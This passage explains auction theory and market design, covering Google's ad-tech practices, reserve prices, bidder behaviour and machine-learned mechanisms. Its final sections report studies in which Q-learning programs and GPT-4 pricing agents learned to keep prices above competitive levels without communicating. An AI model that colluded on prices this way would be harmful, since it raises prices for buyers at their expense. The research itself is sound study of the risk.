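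Enforcement has been slow to start. In an August status report to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) said the parties were still reviewing a proposal to protect the Technical Committee's members and staff from legal costs. The appeal could also undo the disclosure rule, because Google is asking the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling. The two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the government filed its final brief on 21 October 2026.

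### When the auctioneer also bids

A separate case concerns a different kind of manipulation, in the technology that places display advertisements on other companies' websites. Google ran the software that publishers used to sell space, the largest exchange, and tools that advertisers used to buy space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the publishers' software and for exchanges. She described several practices that gave Google's own exchange an advantage in the auctions.

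Under a practice called Last Look, Google's exchange learned what rival exchanges had offered for an impression before it settled its own price. Suppose a rival's best offer is $3 and a buyer on Google's exchange would pay $5. In a sealed first-price auction, that buyer would have to guess the rival's offer and might bid $4. With Last Look, it can win at $3.01. The publisher receives 99 cents less, and the rival exchange learns that it wins mainly when no buyer on Google's exchange wants the impression. Another practice, First Look, let Google's exchange buy some impressions before other exchanges could compete.

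Neither requires any mathematics. Last Look resembles the planted late bid that Vickrey warned about. Auction theory generally assumes that the auctioneer follows the announced rules and keeps the bids sealed, but Google had a stake in both sides of the sale.

The theory applies more directly to Google's 2019 pricing rules, which barred publishers from setting higher floors for Google's exchange than for its rivals, as they had been doing. Optimal auction theory supports the publishers' practice. If the strong bidder has values between 0 and 2 and the weak one has values between 0 and 1, their virtual values reach zero at 1 and 1/2. A publisher offering one impression to each should therefore set floors of 1 and 1/2, which earn it 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 on average. The best single floor is 2/3, which earns it 2/3. The rule would cost such a publisher about 11 per cent of its revenue.

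In its September 2026 remedies decision in that case, the court ordered Google to open up its ad-placement technology but rejected the Justice Department's request for a breakup. The department has left open the possibility of an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

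## What the theory must know about bidders

The publisher that charged a strong bidder a floor of 1 and a weak bidder a floor of 1/2 earned 3/4 on average, but only because it knew which bidder was which. If it mixed them up, the weak bidder would never buy and the strong one would pay 1/2 three times in four. The publisher would earn 3/8, less than the 2/3 it could get from a single floor for both. Some economists conclude from cases like this that auction theory helps only those who already have detailed data and a good model of how people behave. Others have looked for rules that work without either.

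### The Wilson doctrine

In 1987 Robert Wilson argued that game theory was strongest in analysing trading rules, which participants know, and weakest when it assumed that they also knew the probability of each value or opinion their rivals might hold. He expected the theory to become more realistic only as economists stopped relying on such assumptions. Designers drew from this the Wilson doctrine that good rules should not depend on details the designer cannot know. Wilson said in his Nobel lecture that his own designs "cannot depend on the common knowledge assumed in exploratory analyses".

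The second-price auction fits the doctrine well. Its rules don't depend on how values are distributed, and a bidder with a private value can choose its best bid without any beliefs about its rivals. The seller needs no more information to run a first-price auction, but the bidders need to know how values are distributed. Two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 should each bid half their value. If high values are more common, so that the chance of a value below *v* is *v*² instead of *v*, each should bid two-thirds of their value.

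A reserve price does not fit the doctrine, because the best reserve depends on how bidders' values are distributed. A reserve of 1/2 is best when values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If they run from 0 to 0.4 instead, that reserve prevents any sale, although an auction with two bidders and no reserve would have raised 0.13 on average. If they run from 0 to 10, the best reserve is 5, and a reserve of 1/2 adds very little revenue.

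### One more bidder

A seller who lacks the data to set a good reserve price can look for another bidder instead. Bulow and Klemperer (1996, *Auctions Versus Negotiations*) proved that an ascending auction with one extra bidder and no reserve earns more on average than the best possible auction without that bidder. If bidders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, average revenue is 5/12 with two bidders and the best reserve, and 1/2 with three bidders and no reserve.

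The proof uses Myerson's result that average revenue equals the average virtual value of whoever wins. With two bidders and the best reserve, the seller in effect receives the highest of three numbers, which are the two virtual values and zero, because it keeps the item when both virtual values are negative. With three bidders and no reserve, the third bidder's virtual value takes the place of the zero. In the example it is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, so it also averages zero, but the seller benefits from its ups more than it suffers from its downs:

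- If the higher of the first two virtual values is 0.4, the option of keeping the item adds nothing. The third bidder sometimes beats 0.4 and raises the average to 0.49.
- If the higher of the two is −0.2, keeping the item raises the seller's takings to 0. The third bidder raises the average to 0.16.

Bulow and Klemperer concluded that sellers should usually work on finding bidders before calculating the best mechanism, and they applied this to company takeovers. In late 1993 the film company Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom, and promised Viacom options on 24 million shares and a $100 million fee if another buyer won. Paramount's directors argued that shutting out rivals had won them a better price. QVC, the rival bidder, challenged the deal, and the Delaware courts ruled in its favor.

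The theorem covers common values as well as private ones, which is unusual among results of this kind. It assumes that the bidders are alike and that the extra one is serious, meaning that it values the item at least as much as the seller does. In Bulow and Klemperer's example, a seller with one bidder earns 1/4 from the best take-it-or-leave-it price, while a seller with two earns 1/3 from an auction. If the second bidder is serious only with probability *p*, the auction earns *p*/3, so *p* must be at least 0.75 for the auction to do as well as the posted price. A seller therefore needs some knowledge of the market to judge how many serious bidders it has.

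The theorem also assumes regularity, which means that a bidder with a higher value always has a higher virtual value. Without regularity, knowing how much customers might pay can be worth far more than a second bidder. Suppose nine in ten customers would pay 1 for an old poster and one in ten, a collector, would pay 100. A seller who knows this can ask a single customer for 100 and earn 10 on average. An auction without a reserve between two customers earns 100 only when both are collectors, one time in 100, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.99.

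Feng and Jin (2024), in *Beyond Regularity*, call irregular distributions ordinary in practice. Their example is a standard exponential distribution in which everyone who would have valued the item below 1 values it at exactly 1. They extend many results, including versions of Bulow and Klemperer's, to a wider family in which virtual values need only rise on average. The poster example falls outside even that family, and Feng and Jin accept that no such result is possible without some limit on the distribution.

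When bidders' information is correlated, a seller who knew exactly how it was correlated could in theory design payments that take all of the bidders' profit, and would earn more that way than by adding a bidder. For this case, Bulow and Klemperer therefore claim only that adding a bidder earns the seller more than the standard kinds of auction would without one.

### What it costs to attract a bidder

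*Auctions Versus Negotiations* does not explain where the extra bidder comes from. The working paper *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* objects that the seller can already infer a good deal about its revenue from whether an auction can attract another firm.

Suppose preparing a bid costs 0.1, firms decide whether to pay this before they learn their values, and values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a reserve, two bidders each earn 1/6 on average before that cost, so both enter. A third would reduce each firm's profit to 1/12, less than the cost, so it stays out. The seller earns 1/3 on average. Now suppose the seller sets a reserve of 1/2, as the standard calculation recommends. If both firms entered, each would earn only 1/12, so one stays out. The other enters because it can earn 1/8 alone. The seller now earns 1/4, not the 5/12 given by the standard calculation,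 which assumes both firms enter.

When firms enter until their profits just cover their costs, the seller loses any value that a reserve wastes. The seller then does best with no reserve above its own valuation. In their draft on Yahoo's advertising, Ostrovsky and Schwarz note that several earlier studies of real auctions estimated the best reserve, and all found that sellers set much lower ones. The sellers may have been making a mistake, or they may have known that bidders are costly to attract.

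In a 2009 paper, Bulow and Klemperer themselves show that auctions can be inefficient when entry is costly. If the seller instead deals with one potential buyer at a time, later buyers can learn from earlier bids before paying for an appraisal. The seller may earn more this way if it can capture enough of the savings. So a designer applying their theorem has to know what it costs to prepare a bid in that industry.

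### A single sampled value

A seller with almost no data can still set a reserve price. Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2014) showed in *Revenue Maximization with a Single Sample* that setting the price equal to one past value earns at least half the optimal expected revenue from a single buyer, for any regular distribution of values.

When Bulow and Klemperer's theorem applies, a price set at one random sample from the distribution of bidders' values earns, on average, at least half as much from a bidder as the best price would. In a second-price auction with two bidders, each bidder in effect faces a price equal to the other's value, which is such a sample. By the theorem, the two together bring in at least as much as the best price would earn from one bidder. Both contribute the same revenue on average, so each brings in at least half of that. If values are spread evenly from 0 to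 1, a random price *r* earns *r*(1 − *r*), which averages 1/6, or two-thirds of the optimal 1/4.

No deterministic rule for setting a price from one sample can guarantee more than half of the optimal revenue. *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (2018) reports that randomising can raise this guarantee by five billionths of the optimum.

A guarantee of half is useful to a seller with one buyer but much less useful in an auction, as the following averages show for values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The middle column uses a sample from outside the auction.

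| Bidders | No reserve | One sampled value as the reserve | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.531 |

With two bidders, a sampled reserve price is no better than no reserve. With three, it is worse, because a sample that is too high loses sales that competition would have secured.

Dhangwatnotai and colleagues extend the idea to auctions in which bidders fall into visible groups, such as bargain-hunters and aggressive bidders on eBay. The seller sets its reserves using bids from the auction itself. This guarantees an eighth of the optimal revenue when every group has at least two members, rising towards a quarter as the groups grow, and half when all the bidders are alike and the market is simple enough. No such guarantee is possible if a bidder is alone in its group, because no other bid then indicates what it would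 pay. Dominant telephone companies in spectrum auctions are often in that position. The results also require independent private values, so they do not apply to oil tracts.

### How much data the optimum takes

Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, asked how many past values a seller needs to come within a fraction *ε* of the optimal revenue. Each bidder's values may follow a different distribution, and the seller sees the same number of past values from each bidder.

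An example shows why the theory needs some assumption about high values. Suppose a buyer values an item at a million with probability 1/1,000 and at nothing otherwise. The best price is a million, which earns 1,000 on average. But a seller with 50 past values sees only zeros about 95 per cent of the time, and then has no way to guess that price.

For distributions without such extreme tails, the number of samples grows with the number of bidders and with 1/*ε*. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, found the exact rates, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With *n* bidders the number grows as *n*/*ε*³ for regular distributions and as *n*/*ε*² for those with thinner tails, such as the exponential. For ten bidders, these formulas give:

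| Shortfall from the optimum | Regular distributions | Thinner tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 per cent | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |

A real seller could need many times more or fewer, but the growth is informative. The last few per cent are very expensive.

*Making the Most of Your Samples* (2014) gives bounds on how much data a seller needs to set a near-optimal price for a single buyer. Halving the shortfall from optimal revenue takes about three times as much data when the distribution of the buyer's value has a thin tail, compared with eight times for regular distributions in general.

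The seller needs more data when bidders' value distributions differ, because it has to rank the bidders against each other. Suppose a bidder offers 100, more than anyone has offered before. If 100 is the most this bidder could ever value the item, its virtual value is 100. If the distribution continues well beyond 100, its virtual value may be only 50. A rival with a virtual value of 70 should lose in the first case and win in the second, and the seller cannot determine from the samples which case holds. Cole and Roughgarden proved that this uncertainty affects the bids that bring in most of the revenue. They conclude that getting close enough to the optimum requires detailed knowledge of each bidder's distribution.

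A seller who will accept slightly less than the maximum revenue can set the price less precisely, because revenue changes little near the best price. In the uniform example, a price of 0.4 instead of 0.5 earns 0.24 from one buyer, or 96 per cent of the maximum. In simulations before their experiment, Ostrovsky and Schwarz found that, for a typical keyword, a reserve halfway between Yahoo's old one and the calculated optimum captured almost all of the available gain. Yahoo still left out keywords with very few bidders or searches because it could not estimate bidders' values for them reliably.

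These results help explain why sellers of spectrum and sellers of advertising have used different parts of the theory. A search engine collects thousands of comparable values within days, but a regulator that sells a frequency band once never will, so it depends on rules that need no data.

### Bidders who know the seller is learning

Cole and Roughgarden assume that the seller already has samples of bidders' values. In practice, the samples are past bids from bidders who will bid again. Suppose an advertiser values a click at $10, has no rivals, and knows that the search engine will set each day's reserve at the previous day's bid. If it bids $10 every day, it pays $10 a click from tomorrow and makes no profit. If it bids $1 every day, it pays $1 from tomorrow and makes $9 a click. A single second-price auction is strategy-proof, but repeated ones are not when each day's bids determine the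 next day's reserve.

Dhangwatnotai and colleagues avoid this within a single auction by using a bid only to set other bidders' reserves, but the problem returns across repeated auctions. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) lists it among the obstacles to running the optimal auction, along with estimating the distributions and explaining to an advertiser why the highest bid lost.

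Even experiments can mislead a seller. Paes Leme and colleagues studied auctions with a different reserve for each bidder, in which the seller discards every bid below its own reserve before picking a winner. If three bidders offer 7, 5 and 3 and face reserves of 8, 1 and 2, the bidder who offered 5 wins and pays 3. They proved that a naive test of such reserves shows revenue falling even when the seller has set them correctly, so a seller with plenty of data but no theory could easily abandon a profitable change.

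### Do people bid honestly when they should?

A strategy-proof rule removes the need to know what bidders believe about one another, but not the need to find out whether they recognise their best strategy. Wilson says in his lecture that he knew experiments had revealed widespread departures from rationality, but "always deferred those topics for later study".

Many people do not recognise that, in a second-price auction, their best strategy is to bid exactly what the prize is worth to them when they know that value. Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, ran second-price auctions in which each participant knew their own value for the prize. Prices averaged about 11 per cent more than they would have if everyone had bid their true value. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, found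 that in second-price auctions with five bidders, about 62 per cent of bids were above the bidder's value, about 30 per cent matched it and the rest were below.

Bidders in a second-price auction are slow to learn from experience not to overbid, because the mistake costs them little. Suppose a bidder has a value of 0.5 and one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Bidding 0.5 earns an average profit of 0.125. Bidding 0.55 changes the result only when the rival bids between 0.5 and 0.55, which happens one time in twenty, and the average loss is then 0.025. Overbidding by 10 per cent therefore reduces the bidder's average profit by about 1 per cent. The seller gains from the error, so a seller interested only in revenue has no reason to correct it.

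Participants in the ascending auctions that Kagel, Harstad and Levin ran for comparison soon learned to drop out close to their values. The format does not guarantee this, since Plott's students often stayed in too long in order to make a rival pay more.

### Obvious strategies

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) proposed an explanation for why people do better in ascending auctions. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a participant might first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

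Suppose a bidder values an item at 100. In an ascending auction at a price of 60, quitting brings a gain of zero, and staying in until the price reaches 100 brings at least zero, so staying is obviously right. In a sealed second-price auction, bidding 100 brings zero at worst, because the bidder may lose, while bidding 120 brings nearly 100 at best, if the rival bids almost nothing. Bidding 100 would earn just as much in that case, but the bidder must compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid to see this. People who do not reason case by case may miss it.

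Li also tested two versions of a mechanism in which participants take turns, in random order, to choose from a set of prizes. The versions are equivalent in ordinary game theory. When participants submitted rankings in advance and a computer chose for them, about 36 per cent of games ended with a different result from the one honest rankings would have produced. When they chose for themselves on their turn, about 7 per cent did.

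Later work casts doubt on Li's explanation for the improvement in bidding, though not on the improvement itself. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), in *Obviousness Around the Clock*, repeated Li's auction experiment with three intermediate formats. Bidding improved when participants saw a rising price after submitting their bids, and improved again when they also saw rivals drop out. Letting them bid as the price rose, the step that makes the best strategy obvious in Li's sense, had no significant effect. Designers can therefore be confident that presentation matters, but they have to test which presentation works.

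### The winner's curse in the laboratory

In auctions with a common value, bidders' mistakes are more expensive. In *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) sold jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to classes of business students by sealed bid. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Practice helps in some settings. *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) found that experienced participants made money in groups of three or four but lost it in groups of six or seven, because they had not learned to allow for the number of rivals. Professional experience doesn't reliably help either. *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) found that construction executives suffered the winner's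 curse just as students did. The executives presumably managed in their own trade, but their rules of thumb from it did not carry over to the experiment.

The error also appears when there are no rivals to misjudge. Suppose a company is worth something between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it. If the buyer offers 60, the owner accepts only when the value is below 60. The company is then worth an average of 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15 on average. Any accepted offer loses a quarter of its amount on average, so the best offer is zero. Most people offer between 50 and 75. Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991), in *An Evaluation of Learning in the Bilateral Winner's Curse*, let people play 20 rounds with feedback, and fewer than one in ten learned to avoid the error.

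A bidder who understands the winner's curse avoids the losses it causes but may not be able to profit from rivals who don't. If the other companies bid their full estimates for an oil tract worth 100 and the highest estimate is 120, an informed company can win only by bidding more than 120. It does better to stay out until its rivals learn or run out of money.

### Misreporting in matches

Participants in the matching procedures for doctors and schools are told that honesty is the best policy, and they have far more at stake than subjects in a laboratory. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, gave 1,714 American medical students a similar matching task, with money at stake, just after they had taken part in the real match. About 23 per cent misreported their preferences in the task.

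Field evidence is harder to obtain because an observer rarely knows what an applicant really wants. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, studied a case where the preference was clear. Israeli graduate programmes in psychology let applicants rank the same place with and without a scholarship. The scholarship had no conditions and the programmes could not see the rankings, yet almost one applicant in five ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that many Hungarian applicants similarly gave up the chance of a tuition waiver worth thousands of dollars.

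These mistakes do less harm than they might. In Israel they were more common among weaker applicants, who were less likely to get a scholarship anyway. They are a bigger problem for research that treats rankings as true preferences, such as the estimates of how much New York's students gained from the new system.

A designer cannot always solve this with an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. *Stable Matching Mechanisms Are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2018) proved that no mechanism can guarantee a stable matching for all possible preferences and also make it obvious to applicants that they should be honest. Better explanations help a little. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) found that many people could learn how the algorithm worked without understanding why they should be honest.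 A description focused on strategy-proofness taught that property better, but the average effect on behaviour was small.

### What each kind of knowledge adds

Applying the theory starts with knowing the auction's rules, because the best bid depends on the payment rule. Bidding one's full value, for example, is best in a second-price auction but earns nothing in a first-price auction. Auctioneers usually publish their rules, which makes them easy to learn, but Google's advertisers did not know all the rules they were bidding under.

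Anyone applying the theory next needs to know about the participants' payoffs, including whether the item has a common value, whether licences are worth more together, what it costs to bid and who might enter. New Zealand's advisers had the rules and a correct theorem but misjudged what broadcasters wanted. In the uniform example, going from two bidders to three raises revenue by 50 per cent, twice the gain from the best reserve price. The seller doesn't need to estimate anybody's value to get this increase, but does need to know how to attract the third bidder.

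Data on bidders' values matter most when competition is weak. A seller with a single buyer and no idea what to charge may earn nothing, and even one sampled value can help a great deal. With six bidders for one item, perfect data add almost nothing. They still matter, however, to a search engine that sells several positions at once.

Facts about behaviour are usually the lowest priority for a designer with a strategy-proof rule. Bidders' errors in second-price auctions raised prices by about a tenth, and a designer can reduce these errors by running an open auction. Some behavioural facts are more useful, such as display advertisers' need for a minimum number of impressions. Each of these facts is a specific regularity found by experiment or in bidding records, rather than a full model of human psychology.

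A bidder's priorities differ from a seller's because it cannot choose the rules or attract entrants, and in most large auctions its best bid depends on what its rivals will do. In 2006, SpectrumCo benefited most from knowing that its rivals were bidding from fixed budgets.

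## Whether software can replace the expert

Almost every gain described so far depended on an expert who could turn a theorem into rules or bids for a specific market. This work is slow and expensive, and companies without access to a theorist have to go without it. Software that could do it would let anyone with a computer use the theory.

SpectrumCo's advisers in 2006 and the designers of the FCC's and Yahoo's auctions all did some version of these tasks:

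1. Reading the rules.
2. Choosing a model, such as one in which rival bidders have fixed budgets.
3. Estimating what the goods are worth to each bidder.
4. Computing the best rule or the best bid.
5. Testing it in a laboratory or a mock auction.
6. Persuading a client or a regulator to use it.

Software has gone furthest with computing.

### Searching for a rule by computer

Myerson's theorem gives the best auction for a single item, but nobody has a general formula for selling several. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proposed having a computer work out a new mechanism for each case. The designer lists the preferences each participant might have, how likely they are, and what counts as a good outcome. The computer then looks for the rule with the best average outcome among those under which nobody gains by lying.

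Conitzer and Sandholm studied how to find the best rule for decisions without payments, such as a committee's choice between projects. If the rule must pick one definite outcome for every combination of reports, the search is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. If the rule may pick a lottery over outcomes, the search becomes manageable, because the computer can adjust probabilities smoothly instead of trying yes-or-no choices. Allowing lotteries never makes the best rule worse, since a definite outcome is a lottery with one possible result.

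Even the easier search grows quickly. Suppose two bidders want three items, and the designer rounds each value to one of five levels. Each bidder then has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible sets of values, and the pair has 15,625 combinations. For each combination, the computer must choose six probabilities (one per bidder per item) and two payments, or 125,000 numbers in all. It must also make sure that neither bidder, with any of its 125 sets of values, gains by reporting one of the other 124, whichever set the rival has. That makes about 3.9 million conditions.

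In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), Dütting, Feng and colleagues ran this problem on commercial software, which took 69 hours. The rounding was so coarse that the resulting auction sometimes charged honest bidders more than their items were worth to them. With finer rounding, the software had not finished after a week.

### Training a network to run an auction

Dütting and colleagues replaced the long table of numbers with two neural networks, together called RegretNet. One takes the bids and sets each bidder's chance of winning each item. The other sets each bidder's payment as a fraction of the value it reported for its expected winnings, so an honest bidder never pays more than it values those winnings. The training program draws bidder values at random, feeds them to the networks as honest bids, and adjusts the networks to raise revenue.

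With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a network trained only for revenue would charge the winner its full bid and appear to earn 2/3 on average. Real bidders would respond by bidding below their values, so the training also penalises regret, the most a bidder could have gained by misreporting its values while the other bids stayed the same.

Suppose two bidders value an item at 0.8 and 0.5, and the winner pays its own bid. If both bid honestly, the first wins and gains nothing. It would have gained almost 0.3 by bidding just above 0.5, so its regret is 0.3. Over all possible values, each bidder's regret averages 1/6. In a second-price auction, honest bidders always have zero regret.

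The goal is the highest average revenue with zero average regret for every bidder. To approach it, the program maximises a score:

score = average revenue − *λ* × total regret − (*ρ*/2) × (total regret)²

The weights *λ* and *ρ* set how heavily regret counts, and the program keeps raising *λ* while any regret remains. With both weights at 1, charging winners their full bids scores 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/18, or about 0.28, which is already less than the second-price auction's 1/3.

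No formula gives the most profitable misreport, so the program has to search for it. In the final tests, it started from 1,000 random misreports, improved each one in 2,000 small steps, and recorded the largest gain it found.

Dütting and colleagues first tried the networks on problems that theorists had already solved. In one, a single buyer wants two items, and the buyer's value for each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Selling the items separately at 1/2 each earns 0.5 on average, and selling them only as a pair, at about 0.82, earns 0.544. The best rule offers either item for 2/3 or both for about 0.86, and earns just under 0.55. Manelli and Vincent published it in 2006, 25 years after Myerson solved the case of one item.

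| Sale | Best auction known before | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, two items worth 0 to 1 each | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| One buyer, two items worth 4 to 16 and 4 to 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| One buyer who wants only one of two items worth 0 to 1 each | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Two bidders, two items worth 0 to 1 each | 0.862 | 0.878 |

Average regret was below 0.001 in every case. RegretNet earned more than the proven optimum in the first sale only because it allowed that small regret. For two bidders and two items, RegretNet earned 1.9 per cent more than the best auction from an earlier computer search. Nobody knows the optimum for that sale. Regret probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since allowing it added only 0.7 per cent to revenue in the first sale.

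RegretNet trained on 640,000 sets of values that the researchers drew from a formula they had chosen, with no information about people. The method assumes that bidders bid their true values when they can't gain by lying, but many bidders in laboratory second-price auctions don't. RegretNet replaces the theorist's calculation, but a seller who doesn't know the distribution of values still has to estimate it from past bids.

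### Proving that lying does not pay

A search for profitable misreports can miss one, and a determined bidder might find it. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) avoids this problem by training only within affine maximizers, a family of auctions that are always strategy-proof. They work like the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, except that the designer can add a bonus to some outcomes and give some bidders' values more weight.

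Suppose the seller of one item adds a bonus of 1/2 to the score for not selling. A bidder with a value of 0.8 wins, since 0.8 exceeds both the bonus and a rival's value of 0.3. Without this bidder, the best outcome would be no sale, with a score of 1/2, so the bidder pays 1/2. This is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, which earns the seller the most expected revenue when two bidders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The guarantee can reduce revenue in larger problems. The auction that earned 0.862 in the two-bidder sale was an affine maximizer, and RegretNet earned more.

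Computers can also check a trained network. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) trains a network to choose the winner of a single item when one bidder's value carries information about another's. Honest bidding is safe in such an auction if a higher bid never turns a win into a loss and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. A solver can search the whole range of bids for violations, which training can then correct. The check took between 21 and 100 minutes on a set of ten auctions. A theorist would once have had to supply a proof, but the solver has to check each auction separately, while a proof can cover every auction of a given kind.

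### Simulated bidders in a spectrum auction

According to d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, companies base their strategies for spectrum auctions on pen-and-paper analysis of much simpler auctions and on watching experts play a few mock ones. They wanted to see whether simulated bidders could help, using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs play a game against each other many times and come to favour the moves that have worked well.

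One study compared two versions of a rule for clock auctions. In its test case, two firms are each bidding for three of the four small licences, and nobody has yet bid for the single large one. A small licence costs $7.72 million and has 60 per cent of the bandwidth of the large one, which costs $12 million. The large licence is cheaper for its size, because the same bandwidth at the small licence's rate would cost about $12.9 million. Each firm would like to drop two small licences and take the large one. They can't both do so, because demand for the small licences is now six and the auctioneer won't let it fall below the four on offer.

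In a Canadian sale, the auctioneer chose a firm at random and processed all of its requests first, so one firm would switch and the other would stay. If the auctioneer instead queued each dropped licence separately, then in two cases out of three each firm would drop one small licence, and neither would free enough bidding rights to claim the large one.

The researchers trained simulated bidders 1,000 times on games of this kind and kept the 976 runs in which the strategies were close to an equilibrium. When firms were sufficiently unsure of each other's values, queueing licences separately could produce longer auctions and more revenue, because the firms avoided switching at the same moment. A simpler simulation, in which every firm bids for whatever looks most profitable at current prices, gave the opposite ranking, so a regulator who relied on it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about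 revenue.

But the ranking reversed again when the researchers added a third firm and a fifth small licence. The Canadian rule now led to longer auctions and higher revenue, although they had time to check for equilibrium in only 46 of the 100 runs of their better algorithm.

The software worked out how firms would behave in the model, but its answer depended on choices that people had made. The researchers decided how many firms and licences to include and how much the firms knew about each other. They drew the firms' values from a model based on a 2014 Canadian sale, and discarded draws that made the game too dull or too large. They also recommend simulating at most ten rounds, though real spectrum auctions can last for hundreds, because a game copied from the rulebook is far too big to solve.

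### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Other programs have found profitable strategies without a model of the market. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its estimates after each result.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs set the prices of competing products. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, an effect known as algorithmic collusion. They sustained the high prices by punishing undercutting with lower prices, which then gradually recovered. The result held when firms had different costs, the number of firms changed, or demand was uncertain.

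The profits in their standard market show why punishment works. Each unit costs 1 to make. Two firms that each maximise their current profit would charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about 1.92. If demand is scaled to 100 potential buyers, each firm earns 33.7 per round at the higher price. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 earns 41.2 for one round, but if both firms then fall back to the competitive price, each earns 22.3. The firm that cut its price therefore gains 7.5 once and loses 11.4 in each round of punishment.

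*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) tested Q-learning in auctions. Two programs, each with a value of 1 for the item, could bid any multiple of 0.05 up to 0.95. Each experiment ran for a million auctions and was repeated 1,000 times. In the equilibrium of a single auction, both bidders bid 0.95 whether the format is first-price or second-price. Revenue averaged 0.95 in the second-price auctions, as in equilibrium, but only 0.24 in the first-price auctions.

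These programs kept no record of past bids, so they could not carry out a plan to punish each other. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference to what a program learns after it outbids its rival. Suppose both bid 0.20, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. In a first-price auction, a program that tries 0.60 wins every time but still earns 0.40, while one that tries 0.25 earns 0.75. It therefore learns to bid just above its rival, and the two tend to end up matching each other at a low bid again. In a second-price auction, every bid above 0.20 earns 0.80, so a program that bids higher does not learn to come back down. When the researchers added an artificial push towards low bids, second-price auctions also ended below 0.95.

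In first-price auctions, the auctioneer can prevent bidding programs from keeping their bids below the competitive level by telling them the lowest bid that would have won. The programs can then work out what every other bid would have earned, and their bids rise close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format.

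Later experiments suggest that the 0.24 result is less general than it looked. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depended on the settings of the Q-learning program. In the baseline tests of *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the format made almost no difference when bidders used Q-learning. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used two other learning methods, and first-price auctions earned more when they used programs that pace their spending. A seller choosing between the formats would need to know what software its bidders run.

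Q-learning also needs a great deal of practice. An advertiser can take part in thousands of auctions a day, so a program can learn from the payoffs. A country sells a given band of spectrum once, and the sale would be over before a Q-learning bidder could learn from its mistakes.

### Language models as sellers and bidders

Language models can set prices sensibly without this practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit and gave it its unit cost, a price ceiling and the results of the last 100 rounds, but did not describe the demand for the product or reveal that the rival was also a program. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

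Prices settled above the competitive level under both instructions that the researchers tried. The first was for the model to avoid anything that would undermine profit, and it brought the firms close to the profit of a single owner. The second was a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price and the single owner's. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first instruction, and the average price was 1.79.

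The high prices came partly from a fear of price wars that appeared in the models' written plans. To test whether the plans mattered, the researchers restarted runs from an earlier round and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its next price by about 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by about the same amount.

When one firm used the cautious instruction and the other used the instruction about selling more, the second charged less and earned more. The best advice depended on the rival, as it does for a human bidder in a first-price auction.

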